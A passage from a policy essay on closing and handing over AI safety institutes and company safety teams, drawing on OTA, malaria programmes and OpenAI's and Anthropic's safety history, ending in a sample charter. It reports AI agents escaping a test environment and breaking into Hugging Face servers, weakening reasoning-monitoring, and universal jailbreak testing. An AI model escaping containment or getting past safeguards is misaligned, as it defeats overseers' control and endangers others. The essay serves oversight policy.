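Others did take up the work, as had been claimed, but slowly. Supporters first tried to move the office's function to the Congressional Research Service, but the Librarian of Congress rejected the idea, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress*. In 2002, seven years after the closure, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, began a pilot programme. It had produced 16 technology assessments by 2019,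 fewer than one a year. The old office produced 750 documents, but these included minor papers, so comparing the two totals is a little unfair to GAO. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* counts 157 GAO reports on science and technology over 16 years, which is still only about ten a year.

GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, with 49 analysts and plans for 140. So after 24 years, Congress rebuilt much of what it had closed, inside an organisation that the Foundation for American Innovation describes as risk-averse. Nobody knows how much the gap harmed the public, because nobody can observe the laws that Congress would have passed with better advice.

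Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office at any time by funding it and appointing members to its two boards. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do so, but the final budget left the money out. Keeping the legal authority on the books was sensible and cost little, but it wasn't enough because no event required anyone to use it.

*Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) compares three agencies that closed, the technology office, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission, with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived. Shockley partly attributes the endowment's survival to the lively network of institutions and organisations around it, which produced political support when it was in danger. Some critics of the technology office, by contrast, said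 it served only a narrow constituency in Congress.

Four cases can't prove much, but the explanation is plausible. A network of supporters protects an agency whether or not anyone still needs it. An AI safety institute that reports mostly to ministers, and keeps many of its results secret for good reasons, may have few supporters when a government wants to save money. If its strongest supporters were AI companies, it might survive for the wrong reasons.

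### A rule for when to stop

A government can compare the harm an institution is likely to prevent with what the institution costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger persists, *H* the harm it would do in a year without the institution, *r* the share of that harm the institution prevents, and *c* its yearly cost. The institution is worth keeping for another year if

p × r × H > c

Dividing both sides by r × H gives the threshold for *p*:

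p > c / (r × H)

This is the burden-of-proof formula, p < W / (W + L), with a value assigned to each mistake. W is c, and L is r × H − c because closing too early still saves the budget.

Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26, which its website still gives as the annual figure. DSIT, the science department that ran the institute until July 2026, planned £60 million a year for the years after 2025/26, until 2029/30. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger, if real, would do £10 billion of harm a year and the institute would prevent 5% of it, or £500 million. The threshold for *p* is then 60/500, or 12%. With the 2025/26 budget it would be about 13%.

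The true cost is now higher by an unknown amount. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*). If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the cost would be £100 million a year and the threshold would be 20%.

The rule is often more useful when applied to parts of an institution. Suppose that a skeleton team costing £6 million a year could keep watch, maintain the tests and prevent 1% of the harm, or £100 million a year if the danger is real. The team is worth funding whenever *p* is above 6%. The other £54 million a year would prevent another 4% of the harm, or £400 million, so it is worth spending only when *p* is above 13.5%. Between 6% and 13.5%, the best choice is to close most of the institute and keep the skeleton team,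 an option that a government would miss if it considered only full funding or full closure.

The rule omits the cost of closing and reopening, which is a reason not to close as soon as *p* falls below the threshold. It also doesn't specify whose harm *H* includes. If British taxpayers fund tests that mostly protect people in other countries, the decision to close depends on whether *H* includes harm to those people.

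### When the harm is large enough to justify anything

Many people who worry about AI think £10 billion a year is far too low. Suppose *H* is £10 trillion, roughly three times what the British economy produces in a year. With *r* still at 5%, the threshold for *p* falls to 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,300. No realistic run of safe years or clean tests could bring *p* that low, so the institute would stay open for ever.

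With *H* that high, even an institute that prevented 0.01% of the harm would be worth keeping if *p* were above 6%. The same argument would justify a second institute and a third. If *H* is human extinction and someone treats that loss as infinite, any institution with any chance of helping passes the test, however badly it performs.

A very large *H*, even if correct, makes the rule useless for telling a good institution from a bad one, and the institution's own staff have the strongest reason to quote a large estimate. On the left-hand side, only *r* describes the institution. If *r* is zero, the institution prevents nothing and no value of *H* can justify its budget. A reviewer should therefore estimate *r* before anybody mentions *H*.

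When *H* is very large, the useful comparison is with other ways of spending the same money. If the institute prevents 5% of the harm and a regulator with the same budget would prevent 8%, the regulator is better whatever *p* and *H* are, because they cancel out of the comparison. People who disagree about AI risk could therefore still agree to prefer the regulator.

### Finding out whether the institute prevents anything

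Malaria researchers sometimes learned *r* by stopping control measures and seeing how much infection returned. During a trial in Garki, in northern Nigeria, less than 5% of people were infected. After the trial ended, the share went back to about 50%, so the measures had been preventing roughly nine infections in ten.

People can be badly wrong about *r* while a programme is still running. The US aid agency ended a malaria project in Zanzibar in the 1980s because it seemed to be failing, and left about $1 million unspent. On the island of Pemba, infection rates then rose from 23% in 1989 to over 60% in 1994. Other things may have contributed to the rise, but the project had probably been preventing a good deal of malaria.

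To learn how much its tests of frontier models add, an institute can compare its findings with a list of every weakness the company's own testers have found in a model, sealed before the institute reports. This is safer than stopping all tests to see what happens, which would be reckless. Suppose the company found 40 weaknesses and the institute found ten, six of which were already on the company's list. The institute then contributed four of the 44 weaknesses found, or about 9%. If the company fixed only two of those four before release, the institute's contribution falls to two of 44, or about 5%.

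This measures a share of known weaknesses, not a share of harm, and one of the four might matter more than all the rest. It also misses deterrence. A company may test more carefully because it knows the institute will look, which would make the sealed list longer. To measure that effect, the institute could randomly choose which of its less critical tests to announce in advance and see whether companies do better on the announced ones. Collecting enough models for a firm answer would take years, but a rough estimate of *r* is still much better than an assumed one.

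The estimate can also fall quickly. If the largest companies stopped giving Britain's institute early access to their models, *r* could drop close to zero within a month while *p* and *H* stayed the same. Giving the institute legal powers might then be more sensible than closing it, which would save £60 million but leave the danger unchanged.

### The Resolution Trust Corporation's last two years

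Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to deal with failed savings and loan associations and sell their assets. By the time it shut down at the end of 1995, it had closed 747 associations and recovered about 85% of the value of the assets it seized, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation*. Critics accused it of both dumping assets and taking too long to sell them.

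The corporation had an end date and a successor from the start. Whatever remained when it closed would go to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC knew the work because it had managed the corporation until early 1992. In December 1993 Congress brought the end date forward by a year, to 31 December 1995, and required the two organisations to set up a joint task force to plan the transfer. They appointed it in February 1994, 22 months before the deadline.

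The FDIC (1995) testified to Congress in June 1995 that the planners had divided the corporation's work into 28 functions and set up 15 joint groups to go through them. The planners were also reviewing 63 computer systems to decide which to keep.

Staffing was easier because managers had foreseen the problem. Since early 1992, both organisations had hired almost all new staff on temporary contracts. The corporation had shrunk from a peak of 8,500 people to about 5,200 by April 1995, and the FDIC had to find long-term places for only about 1,300 of them.

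A lot of work remained. The FDIC expected to take over $8–10 billion in unsold assets, about 300 failed thrifts that still had to be wound up, and 700 active contracts. Another 1,400 contracts were complete except for the paperwork. Many of the assets were hard to sell, such as land with hazardous waste on it, because the easier cases had been handled first.

The planners therefore wanted to set money aside before the closing date, a safeguard the district in western Kenya had lacked. The money would include a reserve in case the economy worsened or lawsuits went badly. The congressional auditors would check whether it was enough, and the FDIC would eventually return whatever it didn't need.

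Even so, Congress forgot to provide for the Resolution Trust Corporation's regulations, so the corporation and the FDIC had to issue a joint notice about whether those regulations would still apply. The testimony is also the FDIC's own account, given six months before it took over the work, and an organisation in that position is unlikely to tell Congress that the planning is going badly. This makes the testimony good evidence of how much there was to plan, but weaker evidence of how well the plan worked.

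An AI safety institute would find some of this harder to copy, because selling seized property is a finite task with visible progress. Temporary contracts could also backfire, because AI researchers can easily find other jobs and the best might leave a year before the end. Paying people extra to stay until the last day would probably cost less than losing them.

### A court and a campaign

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried people accused of war crimes, followed a completion strategy and left its remaining duties to a successor body. A criminal court needs a successor because some of its duties continue after the last trial. Witnesses may still be in danger, prisoners still have years to serve, and new evidence may turn up that helps someone the court convicted.

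An AI safety institute has similar duties. An employee who tells it in confidence that a company is hiding dangerous test results needs somebody to keep the disclosure secret for as long as the employee works in the industry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed whistleblower protection among the gaps in Britain's framework, so a careless closure now could expose people the law doesn't protect well.

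Freedom to Marry, an American group that campaigned for same-sex marriage, closed after the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that same-sex couples have a right to marry. The March of Dimes had kept going after the polio vaccine, but a court could achieve Freedom to Marry's goal with one public ruling, which officials nationwide then had to apply whether or not the campaign existed.

Only a few tasks in AI safety are like that. If a government set up a team to obtain legal powers for testing frontier models, the team could disband once the law was in force. But a later parliament can repeal an Act, and a later court can overturn a ruling. Somebody should therefore keep the team's research and contact list, and the team should agree before disbanding on what would bring it back together, such as a court's decision to hear a new challenge.

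### Handing over an AI safety institute

These cases suggest a procedure, which should start about two years before the closing date.

1. List every duty that someone will still need after the institute closes. Ask the people who use its work as well as its staff, because staff tend to forget things that they do without thinking.
2. Name one owner for each duty, and make sure the owner has agreed and has the money. "The relevant departments" is not an owner.
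3. Move the data, methods and agreements early enough for the new owner to practise. The new owner should repeat a test that the institute has already run and get the same result before the old staff leave.
4. Write down which events would restart the work, who watches for them and who has to act.
5. End the institute's authority to spend money on anything else, so that a new mission needs new permission.

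The following table applies the first two steps to an institute like Britain's. The owners are suggestions, and one of them doesn't exist yet.

| Duty that remains | Possible owner | What has to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each new frontier model | The regulator that the Commons committee proposed | Specialist staff and access to models |
| Simulated networks for cyber tests | National Cyber Security Centre | The engineers who maintain them |
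| Public test software such as Inspect | A university or nonprofit | Several years of maintenance money |
| Unfinished research grants | The national research funding agency | The unspent money and someone to read the results |
| Confidential results and sources | A government body with secure archives | Rules on who may open them, and when |
| Watching for the reopening triggers | A national measurement laboratory | A small budget that nobody can divert |

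If the first row has no owner, the institute shouldn't close. It could still end its finite programmes and shrink.

Access agreements are the hardest thing to pass on. Where access is voluntary, as in Britain, a company that has agreed to work with one body has no duty to work with its successor. It may well refuse if the successor is a regulator that could use the results against it. The institute should deal with this when it signs the agreement, by adding a clause that transfers it to a named type of successor. Companies would accept such a clause more readily while they still want something from the institute.

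Some records are dangerous to keep. A file that explains how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon is useful to later testers, but it could also help someone who steals it build one. The institute should decide whether to transfer, seal or destroy each of these files, and record the decision. It should also keep its old tests and results in a form that lets a later team rerun the tests.

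### Triggers for reopening

Reopening a programme can work, although in both Madagascar and Uganda malaria had returned before spraying resumed. Madagascar had let malaria control lapse until even its treatment centres had closed, and it brought the disease back under control when it resumed spraying. Uganda also regained control after restarting spraying.

A late restart does more harm when the danger grows quickly. Malaria cases in Sri Lanka rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969, or about fivefold a year if growth was steady. At that rate, a trigger for restarting work set at 1,000 cases would have been reached after about 14 months, and one set at 100,000 after about four years.

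For AI, the trigger also has to allow for the time needed to rebuild a team. The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete has recently doubled every five months. If hiring and restoring access takes a year, that length would grow about fivefold in the meantime at the same pace, so the trigger should go off when models reach about a fifth of the level that worries people. Congress took seven years to begin replacing its technology office, long enough for almost 17 doublings at that pace.

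A workable trigger might be: "If any model completes more than half of these 20 tasks without human help, the minister must restart the programme within 30 days or explain to Parliament why not." The tasks have to exist already, with a secure copy that companies can't train on. Someone has to run them on every new frontier model with a fixed amount of effort, because a trigger gives no protection if nobody is monitoring it. In Sri Lanka, surveillance had weakened before malaria returned.

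A sensitive trigger will produce false alarms, so the first stage can be cheap, perhaps a six-week study by the skeleton team. Only a confirmed result would bring back the full programme. A company's refusal to share a model should also trigger the first stage, because otherwise companies could keep the programme closed by withholding their models.

### New missions

Staff who expect their institution's work to end will look for a new mission, as the March of Dimes did. Some of their ideas will be good, but a simple safeguard is to treat each one as a proposal for a new institution. Its supporters would have to get permission from whoever approved the original mandate, write a completion criterion for the new task, and explain why this institution should do it rather than another.

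British ministers did something close to this in October 2026, perhaps without meaning to. They gave a new AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million to detect biological threats with AI, although the AI Security Institute already studied biological risks. A separate body costs more to set up, and the two may overlap. But a future government can close either and keep the other, and Parliament can see what each costs.

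The rule needs an exception for emergencies, because a new danger might appear while the legislature is away. The institute could start work at once under a permission that expires after six months. If nobody has approved the mission by then, the staff would write up what they have found and stop.

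## Safety teams inside AI companies

The managers of an AI company can close a safety team without telling anyone outside the company what the team cost, what it found or who will take over its work. A minister who closes a public institute, by contrast, has to answer questions about it in Parliament. Since 2024, OpenAI has disbanded three teams with safety-related missions and may have disbanded a fourth. Nobody has claimed that any of these teams had finished its work.

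### Why a company may want an early finish

Safety teams inside AI companies mostly face pressure to say that a problem is solved, whereas staff at a government institute may be tempted to prolong one because their budget depends on it. A company team that finds a serious danger can delay a product while competitors keep selling theirs, and the managers who lose that revenue also decide how big the team will be next year.

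In early August 2026, OpenAI delayed its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a level the company called critical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

A company may also keep a safety team that no longer does anything useful, just as it may support a weak institute, because the team's existence reassures customers and regulators. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a team from an effective one, because companies keep most test results, budgets and internal objections confidential.

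### Ten months of a four-year plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical challenges of aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work.

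Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The company also promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. The team had lasted a little over ten months, about a fifth of its planned term.

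Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the computing power it was promised, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who stayed anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

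One source said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, or 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. Even 20% each year would have been less than it seemed, because the figure referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

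In November 2023, Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Most sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after that, but one said the team had been short from the start. Either way, the team depended heavily on Sutskever's influence and had no other protection once that influence was gone.

When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. In Kahn's summary, they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

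That may have been a sound scientific judgment, since it is hard to test a method for controlling a system that nobody has built. But it also replaced a task due by July 2027 with ongoing work that has no end date.

### What the goal left out

A usable completion criterion has seven parts, and OpenAI's goal had some of them.

| Part | What OpenAI published in July 2023 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
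| Quantity | "Increasingly useful metrics for progress" | The names of the metrics |
| Threshold | Core challenges solved, with very high confidence | A number |
| Systems covered | AI much smarter than humans | Any such system to test |
| Time window | Four years to finish | How long a solution had to keep working |
| Search effort | Training misaligned models on purpose, to see whether the methods catch them | How many models, and who trains them |
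| Judge | The machine learning and safety community | A way to find out what it thinks |
| Failure | A hope that the findings would help people plan | A result that would count as failure |

This goal is still better than the ones most governments have set for their institutes. It had a deadline, and OpenAI accepted, though only in a footnote, that solving the problem included convincing outside researchers that it had done so.

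The Superalignment team could have made its goal much easier to check by adding interim targets, such as "By July 2025, our methods will catch at least 19 of 20 models that an outside group has secretly trained to misbehave." Another team could have run that test after Superalignment closed, and the public would have learned something whether the methods passed or failed.

### Who took over the work

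OpenAI reassigned Superalignment's staff, but that did not in itself make anyone else responsible for the team's goal. The company still had an alignment lead, co-founder John Schulman, who left for its rival Anthropic in August 2024. By then, only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) remained, a former researcher estimated in Fortune (2024). OpenAI defines AGI roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. If the company still stands by its four-year goal, the deadline is July 2027, but apparently nobody has publicly agreed to report whether OpenAI met it.

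OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web. It closed even though Brundage wrote in a farewell post that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either.

The handover was better this time. According to Brundage's post, the economic research would go to OpenAI's new chief economist, and some other projects to a new group called Mission Alignment. OpenAI would spread the remaining staff across other teams.

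But Mission Alignment lasted only about 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". A spokesperson said the staff would do similar work in other roles but did not say which, and the company called the change routine reorganisation, according to Data Phoenix. Achiam had left OpenAI by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Anyone tracing a project from AGI Readiness would probably lose track of it after Mission Alignment closed.

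Accounts of the Mission Alignment team's job differ, so it is harder to say what protection the public lost when OpenAI closed it. Platformer describes a team that promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes the company's description of the team's job as keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The team had only seven people and could hardly have replaced Superalignment, though some reporters have called it a successor.

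OpenAI disputes the most recent reported closure, that of its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company broke up the team at the end of July 2026, but a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in different teams now handle biological and cyber risks. The spokesperson said they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, whom OpenAI had not previously named in that role.

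This arrangement provides a named owner, which the Superalignment goal never had, and it could work well. Risk specialists who sit beside the engineers may get problems fixed faster than a central team that files reports. But they now work inside the teams that want to release the product, and no single team looks at all the risks together.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company safety frameworks use another kind of criterion. The developer lists dangerous abilities, sets levels for them, and promises stronger safeguards before a model reaches the next level. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

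A capability level shows when a safety team has more to do, much as a reopening trigger does, but it can't show that the team has finished. Still, it is falsifiable, and unlike the Superalignment goal, it has a consequence. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 suggests that a criterion of this kind can affect a product, although the company has not said who decided to slow down.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version of its policy instead includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with provisions for external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

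Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The argument has some force. Suppose four companies are about to build equally dangerous models and one of them pauses for a year. The public still faces three dangerous models, and the company that worried most has fallen behind. On the other hand, three dangerous models are better than four, and a company that stopped selling its best product would give governments a warning they could hardly ignore. All four companies could also make the same argument, and then none would pause.

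The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The more practical worry is that if Anthropic can't keep such a promise, other companies have even less reason to make one.

### When a revision is learning

Anthropic made the change at least partly because it had learned that its forecast about its rivals was wrong. According to Shapero, the company explained that it had hoped for an industry consensus on risks that had not emerged.

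Anthropic's earlier wording, which PC Gamer quotes, required a temporary pause in training if the company's scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have written then that it would pause only if they did. That would have been a weaker promise, and fewer people would have relied on it.

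A revision probably reflects learning if it follows from a discovery about the danger or the test, and if the company would also have accepted a discovery that made the rule stricter. It is probably a way to escape the rule if the only change is that the rule has become harder to keep. Anthropic's revision falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic did not cite a reduced danger among its reasons, and pausing had clearly become more burdensome. But rivals' actions also affect how much a pause would protect the public, so the reason wasn't purely commercial.

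When a company relaxes a safety rule, the timing would help outsiders judge the change. The company gains little if its models are still far below the level at which the rule applies, but a great deal if it is a month from a release. Outsiders usually can't see how close the next model is to that level or to release. A company could deal with this by applying the old rule to every model already in training, publishing the results, and using the new rule only for later models.

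A clear record of changes also helps, and Anthropic keeps a fairly good one. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026. The first four revisions took 29 months and the next four took less than five, so readers have to check carefully which promise applied to which model. For most of the recent versions, Anthropic also publishes a marked-up copy that shows every change. Version 3.0, which removed the pause, has no marked-up copy listed, probably because so much of its text was new.

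According to GovAI, these frameworks have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. A rule that a company might later want to escape is safer in law, because the company can't revise a law by itself. But legislators can write bad rules and take years to fix them.

### What finishing looks like from the inside

In the 2024 essay *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, tried to describe the goals that Anthropic or a similar company would need to achieve for the development of superhuman AI to go well. The essay divides the work into three stages.

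In the first stage, AI can't yet do most human work. The company has to keep up with the most capable developers and find ways to get useful safety research out of early systems, even if those systems are misaligned. In the second, AI does much of the research. In the third, AI is superhuman in most respects, and Bowman lists no tasks for the company. By then, Bowman expected, governments would be heavily involved, AI systems would handle the remaining research better than people could, and it would probably be too late to recover from a major mistake.

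Bowman's essay is useful because it defines when a company's safety work would be finished. That point comes when the company has no important decisions left to make, which is easier to observe than whether AI is safe. But a company whose safety work had failed completely might also have no important decisions left, so this test can't distinguish success from disaster. The essay's first requirement for safety is that the company stay among the leading AI developers, which the company also has a financial interest in doing.

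Two years later, people close to the work said one important safeguard was getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour early. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that nobody yet knows how to develop and deploy models safely without being able to monitor them, and that this ability is declining. They quote OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who called it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". This is one measure among many, but a company whose monitoring is getting weaker has little basis for announcing that its safety work is nearly done.

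### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote that document as an open letter a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff. Their case is relevant to whether employees could safely dispute a company's claim that it had succeeded.

Two of them had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

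OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

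The researchers' accounts are more specific. Korbak said a manager cited the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which was part of the job, and gave this reason only verbally. Wang said OpenAI's reason concerned access to an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had that access for recruiting, had asked for it to be removed, and accidentally opened a sensitive message but reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

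Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence and both sides have interests at stake. The researchers have reputations to protect, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies need to keep some security information secret, and an employee who sincerely cares about safety can still mishandle a document.

The case is also only indirect evidence about dissent, because none of the three had publicly contradicted a claim that a model was safe. Korbak and colleagues give some evidence that dissent was possible. They write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, about slowing AI development, and that, until their dismissal, the company had encouraged staff to disagree openly.

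Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings could discourage people from speaking up. Remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, but not exactly what the three did wrong. An employee who thinks a safety result is weaker than the company claims may have to show someone a confidential document to prove it, and without a clear rule on sharing such documents, the sensible choice is to keep quiet.

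Money has also discouraged criticism in the past. Kahn reported that until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and was fixing the paperwork. But while the clause was in force, anyone who left the Superalignment team and said it had not met its goal risked losing their shares.

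### The least a team charter needs

A charter can make the closure of a safety team public and show what work remains unfinished, though it can't stop managers from closing a team they control. This gives managers a reason to reconsider and outsiders a record to check. A short charter could do this with a published goal, protected resources, an outside reader and a written handover.

The goal should have all seven parts of a completion criterion and at least one interim target a year, so that a team that closes early still leaves some results. The charter should also name who may change the goal, and require a verdict on whether the team met the old version before a new one applies.

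A company should state the resources it promises a safety team in units that nobody can reinterpret, such as "two million chip-hours every quarter" (an illustrative figure). A commitment in that form would have prevented the argument over what 20% meant. The company should also publish how much the team received and how many of its requests managers refused. For stronger protection, it could pay for the computing power in advance and let a separate nonprofit control the account.

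The outside reader should be a person or organisation with no job, shares or contracts at the company. The reader would see the test results, any change to the goal and the reasons for any closure, and would publish a short opinion on each. The company should give team members written permission to speak to the reader without a manager present, and a list of what they may share. If the company fires a team member, the reader should see the file within a month. METR came close to this role in the Hugging Face investigation, but only for one incident and at OpenAI's invitation.

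When a company closes a safety team, it should publish a handover plan that gives each unfinished task a single owner, resources and a deadline. If an owner leaves, the company should name a replacement. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, this would have required it to say who was now responsible for solving the core problems of alignment by July 2027, or to announce that it had dropped that deadline.

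## A worked charter for a national AI safety institute

Suppose a mid-sized country opens an AI safety institute on 1 January 2028 with a budget of £40 million a year. Its four tasks are to build a test for one named risk, find out whether the safeguards on released models are improving, test new frontier models before release, and advise ministers. The figures in its charter are illustrative, except for the baseline for the safeguards task, which comes from the British institute's tests.

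### The safeguards baseline

A model's *safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with, for example, a biological attack. A *universal jailbreak* is a reusable method of getting past them for a wide range of forbidden requests. The longer experts need to find one, the stronger the safeguards.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one, roughly a 40-fold increase. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that "huge strides are being made".

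Two systems and one kind of misuse are too few for a strong baseline, though. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and in 2026 it found another in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Progress was also uneven. One model's safeguards took five hours to defeat for biological misuse but ten minutes for another kind.

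An average would hide this unevenness, and attackers can choose the weakest model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using the nonprofit's tools would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Finding one cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack up to about $14,000. The charter therefore requires every model to withstand attack.

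Expert hours are also becoming outdated as a measure of effort, because searches for jailbreaks can now be automated. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours in an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A charter therefore has to specify both human and machine effort.

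Testers can show that a universal jailbreak has become harder to find, but no amount of effort will show that a model has none. Four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria in GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still says that some probably exist for any model of this type.

### How many tests the safeguards task needs

The charter requires a search for universal jailbreaks that uses 70 expert hours (ten times the better result in the baseline) and 10,000 chip-hours. A model "holds" if the search finds none. The threshold is met when the panel that judges the institute is 95% confident that fewer than 10% of models would fail.

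If 10% of models would fail, the chance that none of *n* models fails is 0.9^n, which first falls below 5% at 29 models (about 4.7%). This is the same zero-event bound as before, applied to models instead of years.

But the charter allows two attempts of two years each, which gives weak safeguards two chances to pass by luck. Each attempt therefore needs 35 models, which makes the chance of a lucky pass 2.5% (0.9^35) in one attempt and 4.9% over both.

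This workload is realistic. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the British institute had tested more than 30 models in about two years. The 35 searches would take 2,450 expert hours and 350,000 chip-hours, half of what OpenAI used on GPT-5.6.

Good safeguards could still miss the target. If only 2% of models would fail, there is a 49% chance that all 35 pass and a 74% chance that at least one of the two attempts succeeds. That risk of missing the target is acceptable if wrongly declaring success is much worse than testing for longer. The 95% figure is also slightly too high, because models from the same company share defences and so aren't fully independent.

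Seventy hours is enough to show improvement on 2025, but not to show that a system is safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking one system without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. The charter therefore also requires a public challenge before anyone can declare success.

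### The first draft

The risk named in the charter is that an AI agent copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there. The four tasks cost £36 million a year, and the other £4 million pays for the judges and a reserve to cover the cost of closing the institute.

| Task | Kind | Yearly budget | Measure in the first draft | Next owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a self-copying test | Finite | £6 million | Published by the end of 2029, and two outside laboratories get matching scores | National standards body |
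| Find out whether safeguards are improving | Finite | £6 million | 35 released models hold, with no failures | National cyber security agency |
| Test frontier models before release | Standing | £20 million | Every new model tested | AI regulator |
| Advise ministers | Standing | £4 million | Four reports a year | Government chief scientist |

The rest of the charter reads as follows.

1. The safeguards task succeeds if at least 35 models are tested and all of them hold, either between July 2028 and June 2030 or between July 2030 and June 2032. Each developer's newest model must then survive a 30-day public challenge with a £100,000 prize. If both attempts fail, the task ends with the answer "not shown".
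2. A panel of seven gives a verdict on every task each year and reviews the whole institute in 2032. A standing review commission draws three members by lot from researchers who have published on AI security and have taken no money from the institute or an AI developer for three years. The country's hospitals, its electricity companies, its statistics office and a foreign AI safety institute choose one member each.
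3. A verdict of "met" or "not met" needs five votes. Otherwise the verdict is "unable to tell", and the panel must publish what evidence is missing and who failed to provide it.
4. The legislature votes on the institute's future by 31 December 2033. If it doesn't, any unfinished finite task ends and the standing functions continue for one year, with the same budget and no new tasks. If it still hasn't voted by the end of 2034, the standing functions pass to their next owners, along with the money.
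5. A company that sells a frontier model in the country must give the institute access 30 days before release. A model that the institute could not test never counts as a good result.
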